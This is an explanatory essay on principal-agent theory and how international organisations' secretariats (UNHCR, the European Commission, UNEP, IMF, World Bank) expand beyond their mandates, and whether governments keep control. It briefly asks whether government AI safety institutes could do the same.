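# How international secretariats expand their own powers, and whether AI bodies could do the same

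## How governments delegate to international organisations

Governments create international organisations, usually by treaty, to do work on their joint behalf. Most of these organisations have a secretariat, which is a permanent staff and its executive head. Each has a mandate, which is the set of tasks and powers that governments formally gave it. Some organisations have ended up doing much more than their founders planned.

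In December 1950 the UN General Assembly, where all member states vote, set up the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR) to help people in Europe whom the Second World War had uprooted. UNHCR says it was given three years to finish the work and disband. According to Loescher's *UNHCR's Origins and Early History*, Western governments designed the office so that it would not threaten their sovereignty or cost them much. The United States wanted it to give refugees legal protection but not material aid. By the end of the 1950s the office was raising money and working in Hong Kong and Tunisia, and it had coordinated relief for Hungarians fleeing the crushed uprising of 1956. The General Assembly made it permanent in 2003, and by early 2025 it had 20,305 staff in 136 countries.

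Loescher gives most of the credit for that growth to the first high commissioners, and some of the evidence fits. The 1951 Refugee Convention covered only people who had fled because of events before 1951, so UNHCR's lawyers argued that the causes of the Hungarian crisis predated 1951. But the UN had also named the office as lead agency for the emergency. The office's founding Statute, reprinted in UNHCR (2002), was also looser than the picture of a tightly bound office suggests. It contains two definitions of a refugee, one tied to events before 1951 and another with no date. Under its ninth paragraph, the High Commissioner takes on any additional activities the General Assembly decides on, so governments could enlarge the office without rewriting its mandate.

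Scholars disagree about what drives the growth in cases like this. Some say officials do, some say governments permit only what they want, and others say the outcome depends on the terms on which governments delegated the task. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The same question now arises about whether they, or any UN office for AI, could enlarge their own powers, and whether governments would let them.

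### Why governments delegate

Governments can act alone or negotiate directly with one another. They delegate a task to an international organisation when they expect that organisation to do something they cannot easily do themselves.

The most obvious reason governments delegate is expertise. Pollack (1999) points out in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam* that some regulations are too complex for ministers to debate in detail, so ministers leave them to specialists.

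A second motive for delegating is to make promises believable. A government may promise to treat foreign and domestic firms alike but later be tempted to favour its own. An independent regulator has less reason to do so. In *Delegation to international courts and the limits of recontracting political power*, Alter cites the political scientist Giandomenico Majone's argument that an agent who must follow a politician's directions cannot strengthen that politician's commitment. Some scholars call an independent delegate of this kind, typically a court, a trustee.

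Governments also want to know whether the others are keeping their side of a bargain. A common agent can check everyone's compliance and report to all of them. And because no treaty can cover every case, governments need someone to settle disputes about what a treaty means. Economists call such a treaty an incomplete contract, and a court fills in the missing details as cases arise.

Pollack adds a less obvious reason to delegate, which is to stop votes from going in circles. Suppose three governments are choosing between plans X, Y and Z. The first ranks them X, Y, Z; the second Y, Z, X; the third Z, X, Y. X then beats Y by two votes to one, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. If every government may propose plans, whoever lost the last vote can always propose one that beats the winner. Giving one body the sole right to propose prevents this, but also gives that body considerable influence over which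 plan is adopted.

Pollack compared these reasons for delegating with the powers that European governments delegated in the treaties of 1957, 1986 and 1992. The reasons explained the tasks of the European Commission and the European Court of Justice well, but almost completely failed to explain those of the European Parliament, which governments strengthened out of concern for democratic legitimacy.

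The gains from delegating also vary with the organisation. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, argue that bargaining costs rise as an organisation takes in more members and more subjects, which makes delegation more useful. They distinguish delegation from pooling, in which governments give up their national vetoes and decide by collective vote. A government can delegate a lot while pooling little, or the reverse.

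### Principals, agents and slack

The standard vocabulary for describing delegation comes from principal-agent theory, which political scientists borrowed largely from economics. *Delegation under anarchy*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, sets out the version that most later work on international organisations uses. It is the opening chapter of a 2006 book.

Delegation, in their definition, is a conditional grant of authority that empowers an agent to act on a principal's behalf. The grant is limited in time or scope, and the principal must be able to revoke it. An actor that can only dismiss somebody is not a principal. The US Congress becomes the president's principal when it authorises the president to design environmental regulations and keeps the power to withdraw that authority, but its power to impeach the president is not enough. In an international organisation, the principal is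 usually the member governments acting together, and the agent is the secretariat or court.

Discretion is the choice of means that the principal deliberately leaves to the agent. A commander who orders a lieutenant to take a hill, but says nothing about tactics, grants a lot of discretion. Autonomy is the range of independent action the agent still has once all the principal's controls are in place, since those controls are imperfect. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but Hawkins and colleagues judged that they had little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for specific results.

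Agency slack is independent action by the agent that the principal does not want. An agent may have great autonomy and no slack at all, if it uses its freedom as the principal would wish. When slack does occur, it takes one of two forms. In shirking, the agent puts in too little effort. In slippage, it moves policy away from what the principal prefers and towards what the agent prefers. (Usage varies: Pollack writes "shirking" for both.)

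*When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) gives one example of shirking and one of slippage. The shirking example is the World Health Organization (WHO). UN inspectors reported in 1993 that it was falling short in its task of improving local health systems, and member states froze its regular budget. The slippage example is the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization, which hears appeals in trade disputes. Several US administrations accused its judges of inventing rules that members had never agreed to, and blocked new appointments. This example is weaker because the accusation came from one member with a stake in the rulings. The paper also mentions another reading, that the first Trump administration's preferences differed from those of its predecessors and it simply wanted to paralyse the organisation.

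### The difference between entrepreneurship and slack

Officials can persuade governments to do something new without disobeying anyone. This is called entrepreneurship, which *A New Statecraft?*, Moravcsik's 1999 article on European treaty negotiations, describes as an effort to induce political decisions that would not otherwise occur. Officials in these negotiations have no votes and no money to offer, so they rely on information and ideas. They can draw attention to a problem and propose a solution, suggest compromises while governments are bargaining, or rally support for the agreement inside member countries. Their success is hard to prove, because even an official who works hard for a decision may be pushing for one that governments would have made anyway.

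Moravcsik also distinguishes between two aims entrepreneurs may have. They may help governments find a bargain that makes some better off and none worse off, or they may try to shift the bargain towards their own preferences. Every government can welcome the first kind of help. Whether officials took the lead is therefore a separate question from whether governments objected, and the answers can combine in four ways.

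| | Governments consent | Governments object |
|---|---|---|
| Officials lead the body into new work | Entrepreneurship without slack: UNHCR's first head persuades the General Assembly to let the office raise funds | Entrepreneurship with slack: UNHCR aids Algerian refugees over French objections |
| Officials start nothing new | Neither: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) works under close direction from its member states | Slack without entrepreneurship: the WHO does too little for local health systems |

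The Algerian case is harder to classify than the others. In May 1957 Tunisia asked UNHCR to help 85,000 people who had fled there from Algeria's war of independence. France, which ruled Algeria and was a founding member of UNHCR, denied that the office had any authority in the matter. Some senior staff also wanted to concentrate on Europe. Auguste Lindt, the second high commissioner, answered that his mandate was worldwide, and Loescher regards his success against French resistance as perhaps the clearest exercise of power in the agency's early history. From France's point of view this was plainly slack. But if the principal is the member governments acting together, one government's objection is not enough to establish slack, and much of the disagreement about runaway organisations is over whose objection counts.

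The evidence for ICAO's place in the table is indirect. Heldt and colleagues inferred slack from governments' reactions, such as extra monitoring or budget and staff cuts, and found none of these at ICAO. They acknowledge that governments may cut a budget for other reasons, and that some slack goes unpunished.

### How governments keep control

Governments can restrict an international organisation in advance, monitor its work, and punish it afterwards. UNHCR's 1950 Statute provided for nearly all the usual tools for doing this.

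- Detailed rules fix what a body may deal with and how. Under the Statute the High Commissioner had to follow policy directives from the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council, a smaller UN body of member states, and could not appeal for funds without the Assembly's prior approval.
- Reporting duties tell governments what the agent has been doing. The High Commissioner reported to the Assembly every year.
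- Appointments let governments pick the people in charge and decide whether to keep them. The Assembly elected the High Commissioner, on the Secretary-General's nomination, for three years.
- Budgets limit what a body can attempt. The UN paid for UNHCR's administration only, and everything else depended on voluntary contributions.
- Other bodies can act as a check. The UN Board of Auditors examined UNHCR's accounts; in other organisations a court reviews whether decisions are lawful.
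- Sanctions include cutting funds, refusing to reappoint officials and narrowing the mandate. Governments can also override the agent, that is, take a decision that cancels or reverses what it did. UNHCR faced the ultimate sanction from the start, since the Assembly had to review whether the office should continue beyond 1953.

These tools were available throughout UNHCR's early growth. The Assembly held its review in 1953 and extended the office for five years, along with the High Commissioner's term. The rule on appeals for funds did not prevent such appeals either, because Gerrit van Heuven Goedhart, the first High Commissioner, went to his former UN colleagues and obtained the approval he needed. We cannot tell whether governments wanted to stop a body just from a list of the controls they could have used.

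Control also has drawbacks. Tight rules reduce the flexibility that made an agent useful, and monitoring takes time yet covers only a fraction of what the agent does. Governments generally have to decide on sanctions together, so when they disagree, they may leave a disobedient agent unpunished. Hawkins and colleagues count the resources used for supervision among the losses from delegating, even when the agent is perfectly loyal. But they think effective delegation is in principle no harder to design internationally than within a state.

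Alter disputes that appointments give governments control over courts. Several regional courts have one judge from each member state, and governments accept whomever a country nominates, so nobody shapes the bench as a whole. She cites Erik Voeten's study of 5,010 rulings by the European Court of Human Rights, which found only 11 occasions when a state probably escaped sanction because its own judge voted strategically. This is good evidence that appointments gave individual governments little control over that court. It is weaker evidence about a secretariat with a single head, whose reappointment governments can refuse.

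Governments have two ways of finding out that something is wrong, which a 1984 article on the US Congress by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called police patrols and fire alarms. In police patrols, legislators routinely monitor an agency by reading its documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. With fire alarms, they give citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, then step in when somebody complains. *The Bureaucracy*, a set of university lecture slides by Magazinnik, summarises the argument that legislators prefer fire alarms because outsiders do most of the monitoring and politicians can concentrate on what their voters care about.

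If McCubbins and Schwartz are right, a legislature that seldom inspects an agency may still control it firmly. The political scientist Rachel Potter objects, in Magazinnik's summary, that agencies move first and can turn procedures to their own advantage. An alarm also works only if someone outside the agency can see the problem and has a reason to report it. Governments that stay silent about an organisation's growth may therefore be content with it, or may not have noticed it.

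### The Commission, the Court and the IAEA

The European Commission began work in 1958 under the Treaty of Rome. It proposes most European laws and checks that member governments apply them. Government ministers, meeting in the Council, can reject its proposals, amend them by unanimous vote and overturn some of its decisions by a weighted majority. But every member state must agree to and ratify any change to the Commission's treaty powers.

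The European Court of Justice began in 1952 as the court of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union. It decides what European law means and whether governments and European institutions have broken it. Governments can reverse its interpretation of an ordinary law by passing new legislation, but to reverse its interpretation of a treaty, they must all agree to amend the treaty.

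The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and runs safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can reject the secretariat's proposals, and a state can refuse to sign an agreement that would give inspectors wider access.

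## The view that secretariats drive expansion

The claim that officials drive the growth of international organisations goes back to Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley. His book *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) dealt with the first European institutions, and *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964) with the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards. In the process Haas called spillover, governments that integrate one part of their economies find that it works badly unless they integrate neighbouring parts too, and officials press them to do so.

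Ruggie and colleagues (2008), in an introduction to *Beyond the nation state*, break the argument into steps. Leaders set a new goal, such as Jean Monnet's plan for formal ties between France and Germany after the war. The project brings in political elites, first for the original task and then for related ones. The secretariat promotes the ideas, monitors governments and seeks further commitments from them. Officials and private groups also find supporters nobody had expected.

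Haas described the best outcome of such work as "upgrading the common interest". Governments negotiating alone tend to settle for whatever the least willing of them will accept. An official may find a larger deal that gives each government something, and such a deal often includes a new task for the organisation. Ruggie, a former student of Haas, drew on this idea when he joined the staff of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan in 1997 and had to win over divided member states. He says the results included the Millennium Development Goals and the UN Global Compact, which enlisted more than 3,500 companies and civil society groups. This is Ruggie's account of his own work, and we cannot tell from it what governments would have done without him.

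Haas found only limited support for his theory at the ILO. Employers and unions sit alongside governments there, which should have given officials plenty of allies. The organisation built up a body of labour law, but its three constituencies wanted different things, and the secretariat could not lead them far. Haas warned against placing too much faith in international organisations and refused to call spillover irreversible.

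Robert Cox, who worked at the ILO for more than two decades, argued in a 1969 essay on the executive head that the quality of leadership might matter more than anything else for the growth of an organisation's tasks and authority. *Pushing the boundaries* (Howarth and Roos, 2017) cites the essay as an example of research that explains growth by leadership rather than formal powers. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) in the 1980s, is an example of such leadership. *The Making of Global Governance*, Johnson's opening chapter in a 2014 book, quotes a colleague who called Tolba the kind of official who would lock government representatives in a room until four in the morning to get an agreement.

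### How officials enlarge a task

Later studies describe what officials do in practice. The steps can come in a different order, and an organisation may skip some of them.

Officials often begin by defining a problem that their organisation could deal with. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (Johnson and Urpelainen, 2012) describes how UNEP did this in the Caribbean. In 1979 its staff warned about oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico and untreated sewage in the Caribbean Sea. Developing countries in the region then asked UNEP to help set up a new body.

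A secretariat that raises a problem is well placed to write the first draft of the solution. UNEP's plan for the Caribbean listed more than 60 projects. Government-appointed experts modified the plan, but they worked from UNEP's list. Johnson argues that such a draft leaves governments to choose between making a counter-offer and going along.

Officials also need allies. In the late 1940s and the 1950s, the UN officials David Owen and Hans Singer wanted a new development agency, but powerful states refused. They encouraged poor countries to use their numbers in the General Assembly to demand one, and the UN Development Programme followed in 1966. In the Mediterranean, UNEP and its scientific allies worked through national environment ministries. Private firms can also be allies, and admirers of Jacques Delors credit the European Commission with recruiting big companies to support the single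 market.

A vague mandate gives officials room to take on more without asking for new powers. According to Howarth and Roos, the European Commission has frequently treated clauses in the European treaties as starting points rather than limits. One clause in the Treaty of Rome allowed it to issue recommendations whenever it considered them necessary. Anne-Marie Burley and Walter Mattli made the related argument that judges on the European Court of Justice could extend European law while appearing only to interpret it.

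In a crisis, officials may act before governments have agreed on anything. The WHO did not issue travel warnings before the SARS epidemic of 2003. Cortell and Peterson report in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations* that its medical staff started the practice themselves, but could not have succeeded without at least the tacit support of some member states.

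Finally, officials can build on what they have already done. After launching its Mediterranean programme, UNEP almost immediately drew up similar plans for the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf. Staff of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization spent more than a decade campaigning for a body to manage food supplies. Governments eventually "requested" a proposal from them, which led to the World Food Programme. Johnson calls this request "post hoc authorization" for changes the officials had already made.

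### Authority that governments did not grant

Secretariats could not drive expansion if governments ignored their officials. Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), explain why governments often listen. They draw on the sociologist Max Weber's idea that people in modern societies accept the authority of rules and procedures because these seem rational and impersonal. An international organisation has some of this authority simply because it is a bureaucracy. It also has expert knowledge that politicians lack. The World Bank, for example, influenced development policy far more than its share of aid money would suggest, because governments respected the expertise of its staff.

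*Rules for the World* (2004) distinguishes four kinds of authority. Rational-legal authority comes from holding an office and applying its rules. Delegated authority comes from the tasks that states hand over, and it is the only kind that governments can take back by a vote. Moral authority comes from serving widely shared values, such as the protection of refugees, and expert authority comes from specialised knowledge.

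Barnett and Finnemore think organisations exercise much of their power through classification. UNHCR's working definition of a refugee, for example, affects whether thousands of people get protection. Organisations can also gain new work by broadening a category. Once "development" came to include basic human needs and the restructuring of whole economies, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had grounds to post advisers to run monetary policy, reorganise rural regions and regulate family and reproductive practices.

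Their argument about security follows the same pattern. If security means the safety of individuals as well as states, human rights abuses inside a country can justify international action. Their example is apartheid South Africa, where the UN became involved after abuses had come to count as security threats. But the UN Security Council, whose members are governments, made that classification. The example shows that a new category can widen an organisation's work, but not that officials widened it.

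On this account, officials need not want more money or power. Barnett and Finnemore point out that many NATO officials opposed NATO's expansion in the 1990s. Cortell and Peterson argue that officials' preferences come from their professional training, which shapes what they think their mandate requires. A doctor at the WHO may sincerely believe that protecting public health means warning travellers, whatever the affected government thinks. But the doctor also knows that the WHO depends on governments for money, which encourages caution.

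Barnett and Finnemore thought this authority could do harm. They call it a "pathology" when an organisation's own bureaucratic culture leads it to undermine its stated goals. Staff may become so attached to their rules that they lose sight of the mission. UNHCR officials, for instance, tended to see refugees as powerless by definition, and so felt no need to consult them about whether they should go home. Organisations can fail like this repeatedly without governments punishing or closing them, so an organisation's survival or growth doesn't show that it is doing its job well.

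The theory is hard to test. Barnett and Finnemore acknowledge that it does not yield laws of the form "if X happens, then Y must follow". It explains why officials might have their own aims and why people might defer to them. Cortell and Peterson object that it does not explain when officials can get their way against governments.

### Officials who design new organisations

Johnson's research offers firmer evidence, because she measured how often officials from existing organisations help create new ones and what happens to government control when they do. In a random sample of 180 intergovernmental organisations from the 2008 *Yearbook of International Organizations*, she found that such officials had helped create 65%. Before 1945, governments created these organisations alone. Officials were involved in creating about 40% of those founded between 1945 and 1949, and roughly 55 to 80% in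 each later period.

Johnson then looked at four ways for governments to control an organisation. They can dominate its funding, hold frequent oversight meetings, keep a veto, or ensure that only government representatives sit on its governing bodies. She calls the weakening of these controls insulation, and she found more of it where officials had a larger part in designing the organisation. Busby (2015), in *Are states losing control to IOs*, a review of her book, reports that organisations designed by officials with little or no input from governments were 46 percentage points less likely to have at least one oversight meeting a year. An organisation shielded from interference in one task can use the same protection when it takes up others.

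The 65% figure overstates how much officials decided. Johnson and Urpelainen sorted a sample of 180 organisations by how deeply officials were involved. Governments alone created about 65 of them. In about 80 cases, the researchers recorded officials as only providing support services for the negotiations. They found that officials had real input into the design of about 35, a fifth of the total. This last number is probably too low, because the researchers assumed a support role whenever the records lacked detail.

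Officials might also have more say in creating organisations that governments care little about, and that indifference, rather than the officials' influence, would explain the weak controls. Johnson (2016), in *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, writes that the pattern holds after accounting for this possibility. She also acknowledges that governments have fought back, for example by earmarking money given to UN agencies for particular projects.

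Her main case study is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science of climate change for governments. In 1985 UNEP officials wanted an international body on climate change, but the United States, the Soviet Union and many other governments preferred to leave the work to their own agencies. UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization held conferences, lobbied Washington and set up a scientific advisory group without waiting for governments. The Reagan administration could no longer keep climate change off the international agenda, so by 1987 it was proposing a panel of its own.

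UNEP and the meteorologists bargained over the panel's design. They also pay part of its budget, which weakens any American threat to withhold money. In 2002 George W. Bush's administration refused to renominate the panel's American chair and campaigned successfully for an Indian economist, who promptly criticised American environmental policy after becoming chair.

This is good evidence that officials changed the options in front of governments, but weaker evidence that governments lost control. The Reagan administration got a body it preferred to the officials' advisory group, and the Bush administration replaced the chair. Busby notes that government delegates still review the panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, though they have less say over the full scientific reports. He also points to the secretariat of the UN climate convention, which organises the negotiations on what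 countries will do. Researchers who compared nine environmental bureaucracies found that it had the least freedom. Busby thinks governments can still cut an organisation's funds, replace its leaders or turn to other organisations when they care enough.

### Why governments give latitude to officials who disagree

Principal-agent theory normally predicts that a principal, such as a government, gives less discretion to an agent whose preferences differ from its own. It therefore seems odd that governments would let officials design an organisation the officials do not want. Johnson and Urpelainen built a mathematical model to show when principals should give more discretion to agents whose preferences differ from theirs.

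In the model, a group of governments faces a new problem that no existing organisation handles well. The governments can leave things as they are, design a new organisation alone, or ask officials from an existing one to help. The officials know more than the governments about how to make such an organisation work, but designing it takes effort, and the new organisation may take over some of their tasks. If the officials put in no effort, the result is no better than what the governments could have designed alone.

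Suppose the possible designs lie on a scale where 0 is the present situation and 10 is the design governments want. How much discretion governments should give officials depends on which point on the scale the officials prefer.

- Officials who want 14 are keener on change than the governments are. They will work hard anyway, so governments can keep them on a short lead.
- Officials who want 8 broadly share the governments' aim. They have good reason to work without much extra freedom.
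- Officials who want 2 gain little from the reform. If the work is costly to them, they will make an effort only if they can pull the design a long way towards 2.
- Officials who want a move below 0 cannot strike any deal with the governments, because every change from the present situation makes one side worse off.

The surprising prediction is that governments must offer more discretion to officials whose preferred design is closer to the present situation, or do without their help. This applies to officials who want only a small change and find helping a heavy burden. If the burden is light, greater disagreement between governments and officials leads to less discretion, as the usual theory predicts.

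Johnson and Urpelainen use the UN's AIDS programme, UNAIDS, to test the prediction. The WHO set up its own AIDS programme in 1986, and by 1990 it had agreements to run programmes in 155 of its 166 member states. The World Bank and four other UN agencies started AIDS programmes too. By 1993 donors including the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands wanted a single body to replace these separate programmes. All six agencies objected. The donors threatened to cut off funds, but the threat was not credible because each agency had knowledge and local contacts that the new body would need.

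The donors then let the six agencies design UNAIDS themselves. The agencies at first wanted a board that they would choose and that would control spending and hiring. They settled for one with 22 rotating seats for governments, permanent places for the agencies and five places for civil society groups. A senior Dutch official complained that the agencies' staff had proved "too powerful". But the donors still got the single programme that the agencies had opposed, and the officials gained influence over its form by agreeing to its creation.

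Two other cases fit the rest of the model. After the 1973 oil embargo, staff of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development helped design the International Energy Agency. They wanted much the same thing as most governments and stood to lose little, so governments welcomed them. In the Caribbean, UNEP wanted to go further than the United States did. The Reagan administration cut its funding for UNEP and examined the agency's proposals closely, and the treaty signed in 1983 lacked the specific targets UNEP had sought.

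The statistics support only part of the theory. Governments acting alone created 64% of the organisations that serve mainly as forums for discussion, but only 23% of the highly technical ones. This fits the claim that governments turn to officials for expertise. The data do not measure how far officials and governments disagreed, so the evidence for the more surprising prediction comes mostly from UNAIDS.

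### What would count for or against the view

If officials drive expansion, the records should show them proposing new tasks before any powerful government asked for them. This would be weak evidence on its own, because officials can guess what governments want and suggest it first. The evidence is stronger when governments refuse a proposal and later accept it under pressure from officials, as happened with the UN Development Programme. If Cox was right, growth should also speed up or slow down when the executive head changes, even if the mandate and member states stay the same.

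Johnson expects officials to have the most success where they hold scarce expertise, have allies outside the organisation and deal with matters that governments do not consider vital. She expects governments to keep firm control of what she calls high politics, meaning questions of national security or survival, which about 13% of the organisations in her sample handle. She also expects governments to keep control when a small group of capable ones already knows what it wants. In the late 1980s, for example, the United States and other rich democracies designed the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, with essentially no input from international officials. Her theory is therefore consistent with a secretariat failing to gain power over nuclear weapons inspections, but it does not predict that one would gain such power against the wishes of powerful states.

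The view would be seriously weakened if new tasks usually began with requests from powerful governments, even on less sensitive subjects, or if organisations with passive staff grew as fast as those with ambitious staff. It would also be weakened if governments routinely reversed what officials had started. Because officials can take the lead with governments' consent, the decisive evidence is what governments wanted before the officials acted.

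## The view that governments stay in charge

Moravcsik accepts that international officials are active and ambitious, but denies that they usually change what governments agree to. In a 1998 working paper, Moravcsik wrote that governments "can almost always efficiently act as their own entrepreneurs". The argument has four steps.

1. Officials can influence treaty negotiations only through information and ideas.
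2. Information gives officials influence only if governments need it and lack it. Bargaining theory predicts that governments who know the issues and one another's wishes will find any deal that benefits them all.
3. Governments usually have the information. They employ millions of trained people, while the European Commission had about 15,000 staff when Moravcsik wrote. Even the smallest government also has far more at stake in an agreement than the officials do.
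4. An official's initiative is therefore usually redundant, because some government would have done the same thing, or futile, because governments do not want the result.

Most of the argument depends on the third step. Moravcsik examines it by asking who is best placed to do an entrepreneur's three tasks of initiating, mediating and mobilising. The governments with most to gain have good reason to put a proposal forward themselves. A small government with little at stake can often mediate well. National politicians already have their own parties and voters to mobilise.

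Officials would need some special advantage to do these jobs better than governments. Moravcsik doubts that Jacques Delors was more creative than François Mitterrand, Helmut Kohl or Margaret Thatcher, though admirers often credit officials with imagination. People may also call an official visionary only because he succeeded. Officials are not obviously more impartial than governments either, since their views on integration tend to be more extreme. National leaders can appeal to European ideals as well as any commissioner. Almost none of the Commission's staff were technical specialists, and its reports drew on meetings that national experts attended.

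Moravcsik allows one exception, when governments are badly organised at home. A package covering customs forms, food rules and industrial standards cuts across many ministries, and perhaps no minister sees its overall value. The firms that would benefit may not have organised, or a ministry close to their opponents may ignore them. A small international staff with contacts in many countries can then assemble the package and find its supporters. But the opportunity is brief, because governments take over once they notice the issue. Moravcsik found that only one of the five major European negotiations he studied fitted this description.

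Moravcsik also criticises how other scholars choose their evidence. They tend to pick a successful negotiation involving a famous official, such as Tolba at UNEP, and credit the official with the success. He compares such officials to the oxygen in a fire in his reply to a critic, *Theory and Method in the Study of International Negotiation* (1999). A fire needs oxygen, but oxygen is nearly always there, so it does not explain why one building burned and another did not.

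### Oran Young's objections

Oran Young, a theorist of international cooperation, had stressed leaders' skill at inventing options and brokering deals. He objected that Moravcsik had missed the main thing such leaders do. Governments bluff, threaten and commit themselves to positions to get a better deal. They can become stuck in those positions, and a third party can help them get out.

Moravcsik replied that a government with a reason to hide its real position from its rivals has a similar reason to hide it from a mediator, a point he took from Young's own work. Democracies also find it hard to hide what they want. If mediators were essential, governments would misjudge one another's wishes, fail to suggest compromises, trust mediators more than they trust one another, and need mediators most when dividing up gains and losses, as in farm policy. Moravcsik found none of these patterns in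 the European negotiations.

Young's other objection was that bargaining between states is plainly difficult. Nuclear arms talks and world trade rounds dragged on for years, and negotiations on climate change and the law of the sea had disappointing results. Moravcsik blamed domestic politics for most such delays. Arms talks moved slowly while some governments lacked enthusiasm, which a better mediator could not have supplied. They finished almost at once after Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet aims.

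The Gorbachev example shows that a change in a government's aims can end a deadlock, but not that mediation would have achieved nothing beforehand. The evidence about mediators comes from open European democracies that had dealt with one another for decades. Moravcsik conceded that governments may find good bargains harder to reach when there are more of them, when some have less capable administrations, or when the rules are looser. Much of the UN fits that description, as do some of the cases that support the opposing view, such as the developing countries in the Caribbean that asked UNEP for help.

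Moravcsik's argument is also limited because he studied treaty negotiations, in which the Commission had no formal powers. He accepts that European administrators and judges are effective in everyday decisions. An organisation might therefore grow through its daily work without a new treaty, and whether governments control that work is a separate question.

### Why counting punishments does not settle the matter

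Governments rarely close an international organisation or dismiss its head. This might mean that officials do as they please, or that they behave because they expect to be punished otherwise. Both explanations predict that punishment will be rare, so we cannot tell from its rarity which is right. Political scientists call this problem observational equivalence.

Suppose governments want each of four secretariats to run five programmes.

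| Secretariat | Programmes the staff want | How governments would respond to extra programmes | Programmes run | Punishments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | Cut the budget, as the staff expect | 5 | 0 |
| B | 5 | Do nothing, because they cannot agree | 5 | 0 |
| C | 8 | Do nothing, because they cannot agree | 8 | 0 |
| D | 8 | Cut the budget, which the staff do not expect | 8 | 1 |

Governments have complete control over A and none over B or C, yet they punish none of the three. They punish only D, because its staff misjudged them. If we counted programmes as well as punishments, we could tell that C exceeds governments' wishes, but we still couldn't tell A from B. ICAO's staff, for example, may have avoided sanctions because they fear the member states or because they agree with them.

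Two kinds of evidence could distinguish A from B. Internal papers might show that A's staff had wanted eight programmes and dropped three. Or governments might disagree with one another and lose the ability to cut budgets, in which case A would expand to eight programmes while B would stay at five.

### How the leading state takes control

Randall Stone, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, argues that the most powerful members control organisations in a way the official rules conceal. Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) draws on archives and interviews at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis. *Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone 2013), a later summary of the theory, distinguishes three kinds of power.

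- Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. It decides what an organisation does in ordinary times.
- Informal power is the ability to get results outside the normal channels, for example by lobbying the head of the organisation. Powerful countries have better information and easier access to staff, and other members usually defer to them on matters they don't care much about themselves.
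- Structural power comes from having a good alternative to the organisation, especially one whose use would hurt other members. A state with such an alternative can influence decisions without ever leaving.

According to Stone, these kinds of power support an unwritten bargain. A powerful state cannot credibly promise to obey rules that would badly damage its interests, because it could leave, while weaker states can because they have no better alternative. The weaker states therefore let the powerful one take temporary control when its interests are strongly affected. In return, they get a larger share of the formal votes than their size justifies, and those votes count the rest of the time.

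If the leading state interferes too often, the organisation loses legitimacy, and weaker members may no longer find membership worthwhile. Stone thinks the IMF favoured American preferences so heavily that it lost much of its legitimacy in developing countries. But the leading state may ignore an organisation that resists it, as the United States did when the UN Security Council failed to support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq.

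In Stone's account, a strong secretariat can be less independent than it looks. Member states sit on a weak Executive Board and delegate a lot to the IMF's management. Stone argues that this gives the United States a back channel, because Washington can deal with a few managers in private. Courts are harder to influence, since judges must justify their decisions with legal reasons.

Stone tested the theory by looking at when the IMF made exceptions to its own rules. He expected to see American influence when the United States pushed for an exception, and only for important countries that urgently needed money. His cases include Mexico in 1994–95, South Korea in 1997 and Russia in 1998. This is a better test than counting punishments, because it compares how the same staff treat different borrowers.

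Stone's theory does not show that governments as a group stay in charge. If the principal is all the member governments collectively, a secretariat that breaks the rules to please one powerful member may be engaging in slack. Stone argues that the other members tolerate this to keep the powerful state involved. Scholars also disagree about how widely the theory applies. In the journal issue that Stone introduced in 2013, Kleine argued that informal practices in European lawmaking arose to accommodate governments with problems at home, and disputed that state power was important there.

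### Staff who adjust before anyone asks

The leading state may not need to intervene. Clark and Dolan's *Pleasing the Principal* (2020) studied the reforms the World Bank required of governments in return for general budget loans between 2005 and 2018. Countries that voted with the United States more than usual in the UN General Assembly had to make fewer reforms, and in less sensitive areas.

One explanation is that borrowers trade their UN votes for American pressure on the Bank to ease their loan conditions. If so, countries with a temporary seat on the UN Security Council should get especially easy conditions, because their votes matter more. These countries do get easier terms from the IMF, but Clark and Dolan found no such effect at the Bank. Their interviews with Bank leaders and staff also produced no evidence of American intervention, and they conclude that the United States "doesn't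 even need to ask" for easier conditions.

Bank staff may be protecting their careers by anticipating what the US government wants, or they may share its views. The Bank is based in Washington, its president has traditionally been American, and Americans made up a quarter of its staff between 2006 and 2015. Clark and Dolan argue that when one state dominates an organisation this thoroughly, the state's power and the staff's autonomy cannot be told apart. Barnett and Finnemore may therefore be right that professional culture shapes officials' aims, but this need not count against government control if a government helped to shape that culture.

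Other evidence suggests that Washington sometimes takes a more active part. In *Do Domestic Politics Shape U.S. Influence in the World Bank?*, Kersting and Kilby (2016) re-examined four earlier studies of the Bank and found that the signs of American influence came mainly from years of divided government, when presidents have less control over the US aid budget and so more reason to work through the Bank. A shared outlook among staff cannot easily explain this, because that outlook would not change with control of Congress.

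Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026), in *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, use a mathematical model to show why a secretariat might tailor its proposals to a powerful state. The secretariat in the model wants only to get projects approved. It has imperfect information about how useful each project is, and a rejected proposal wastes its work and damages its reputation. The powerful state cares about a project's political value, while the other members want projects to promote development.

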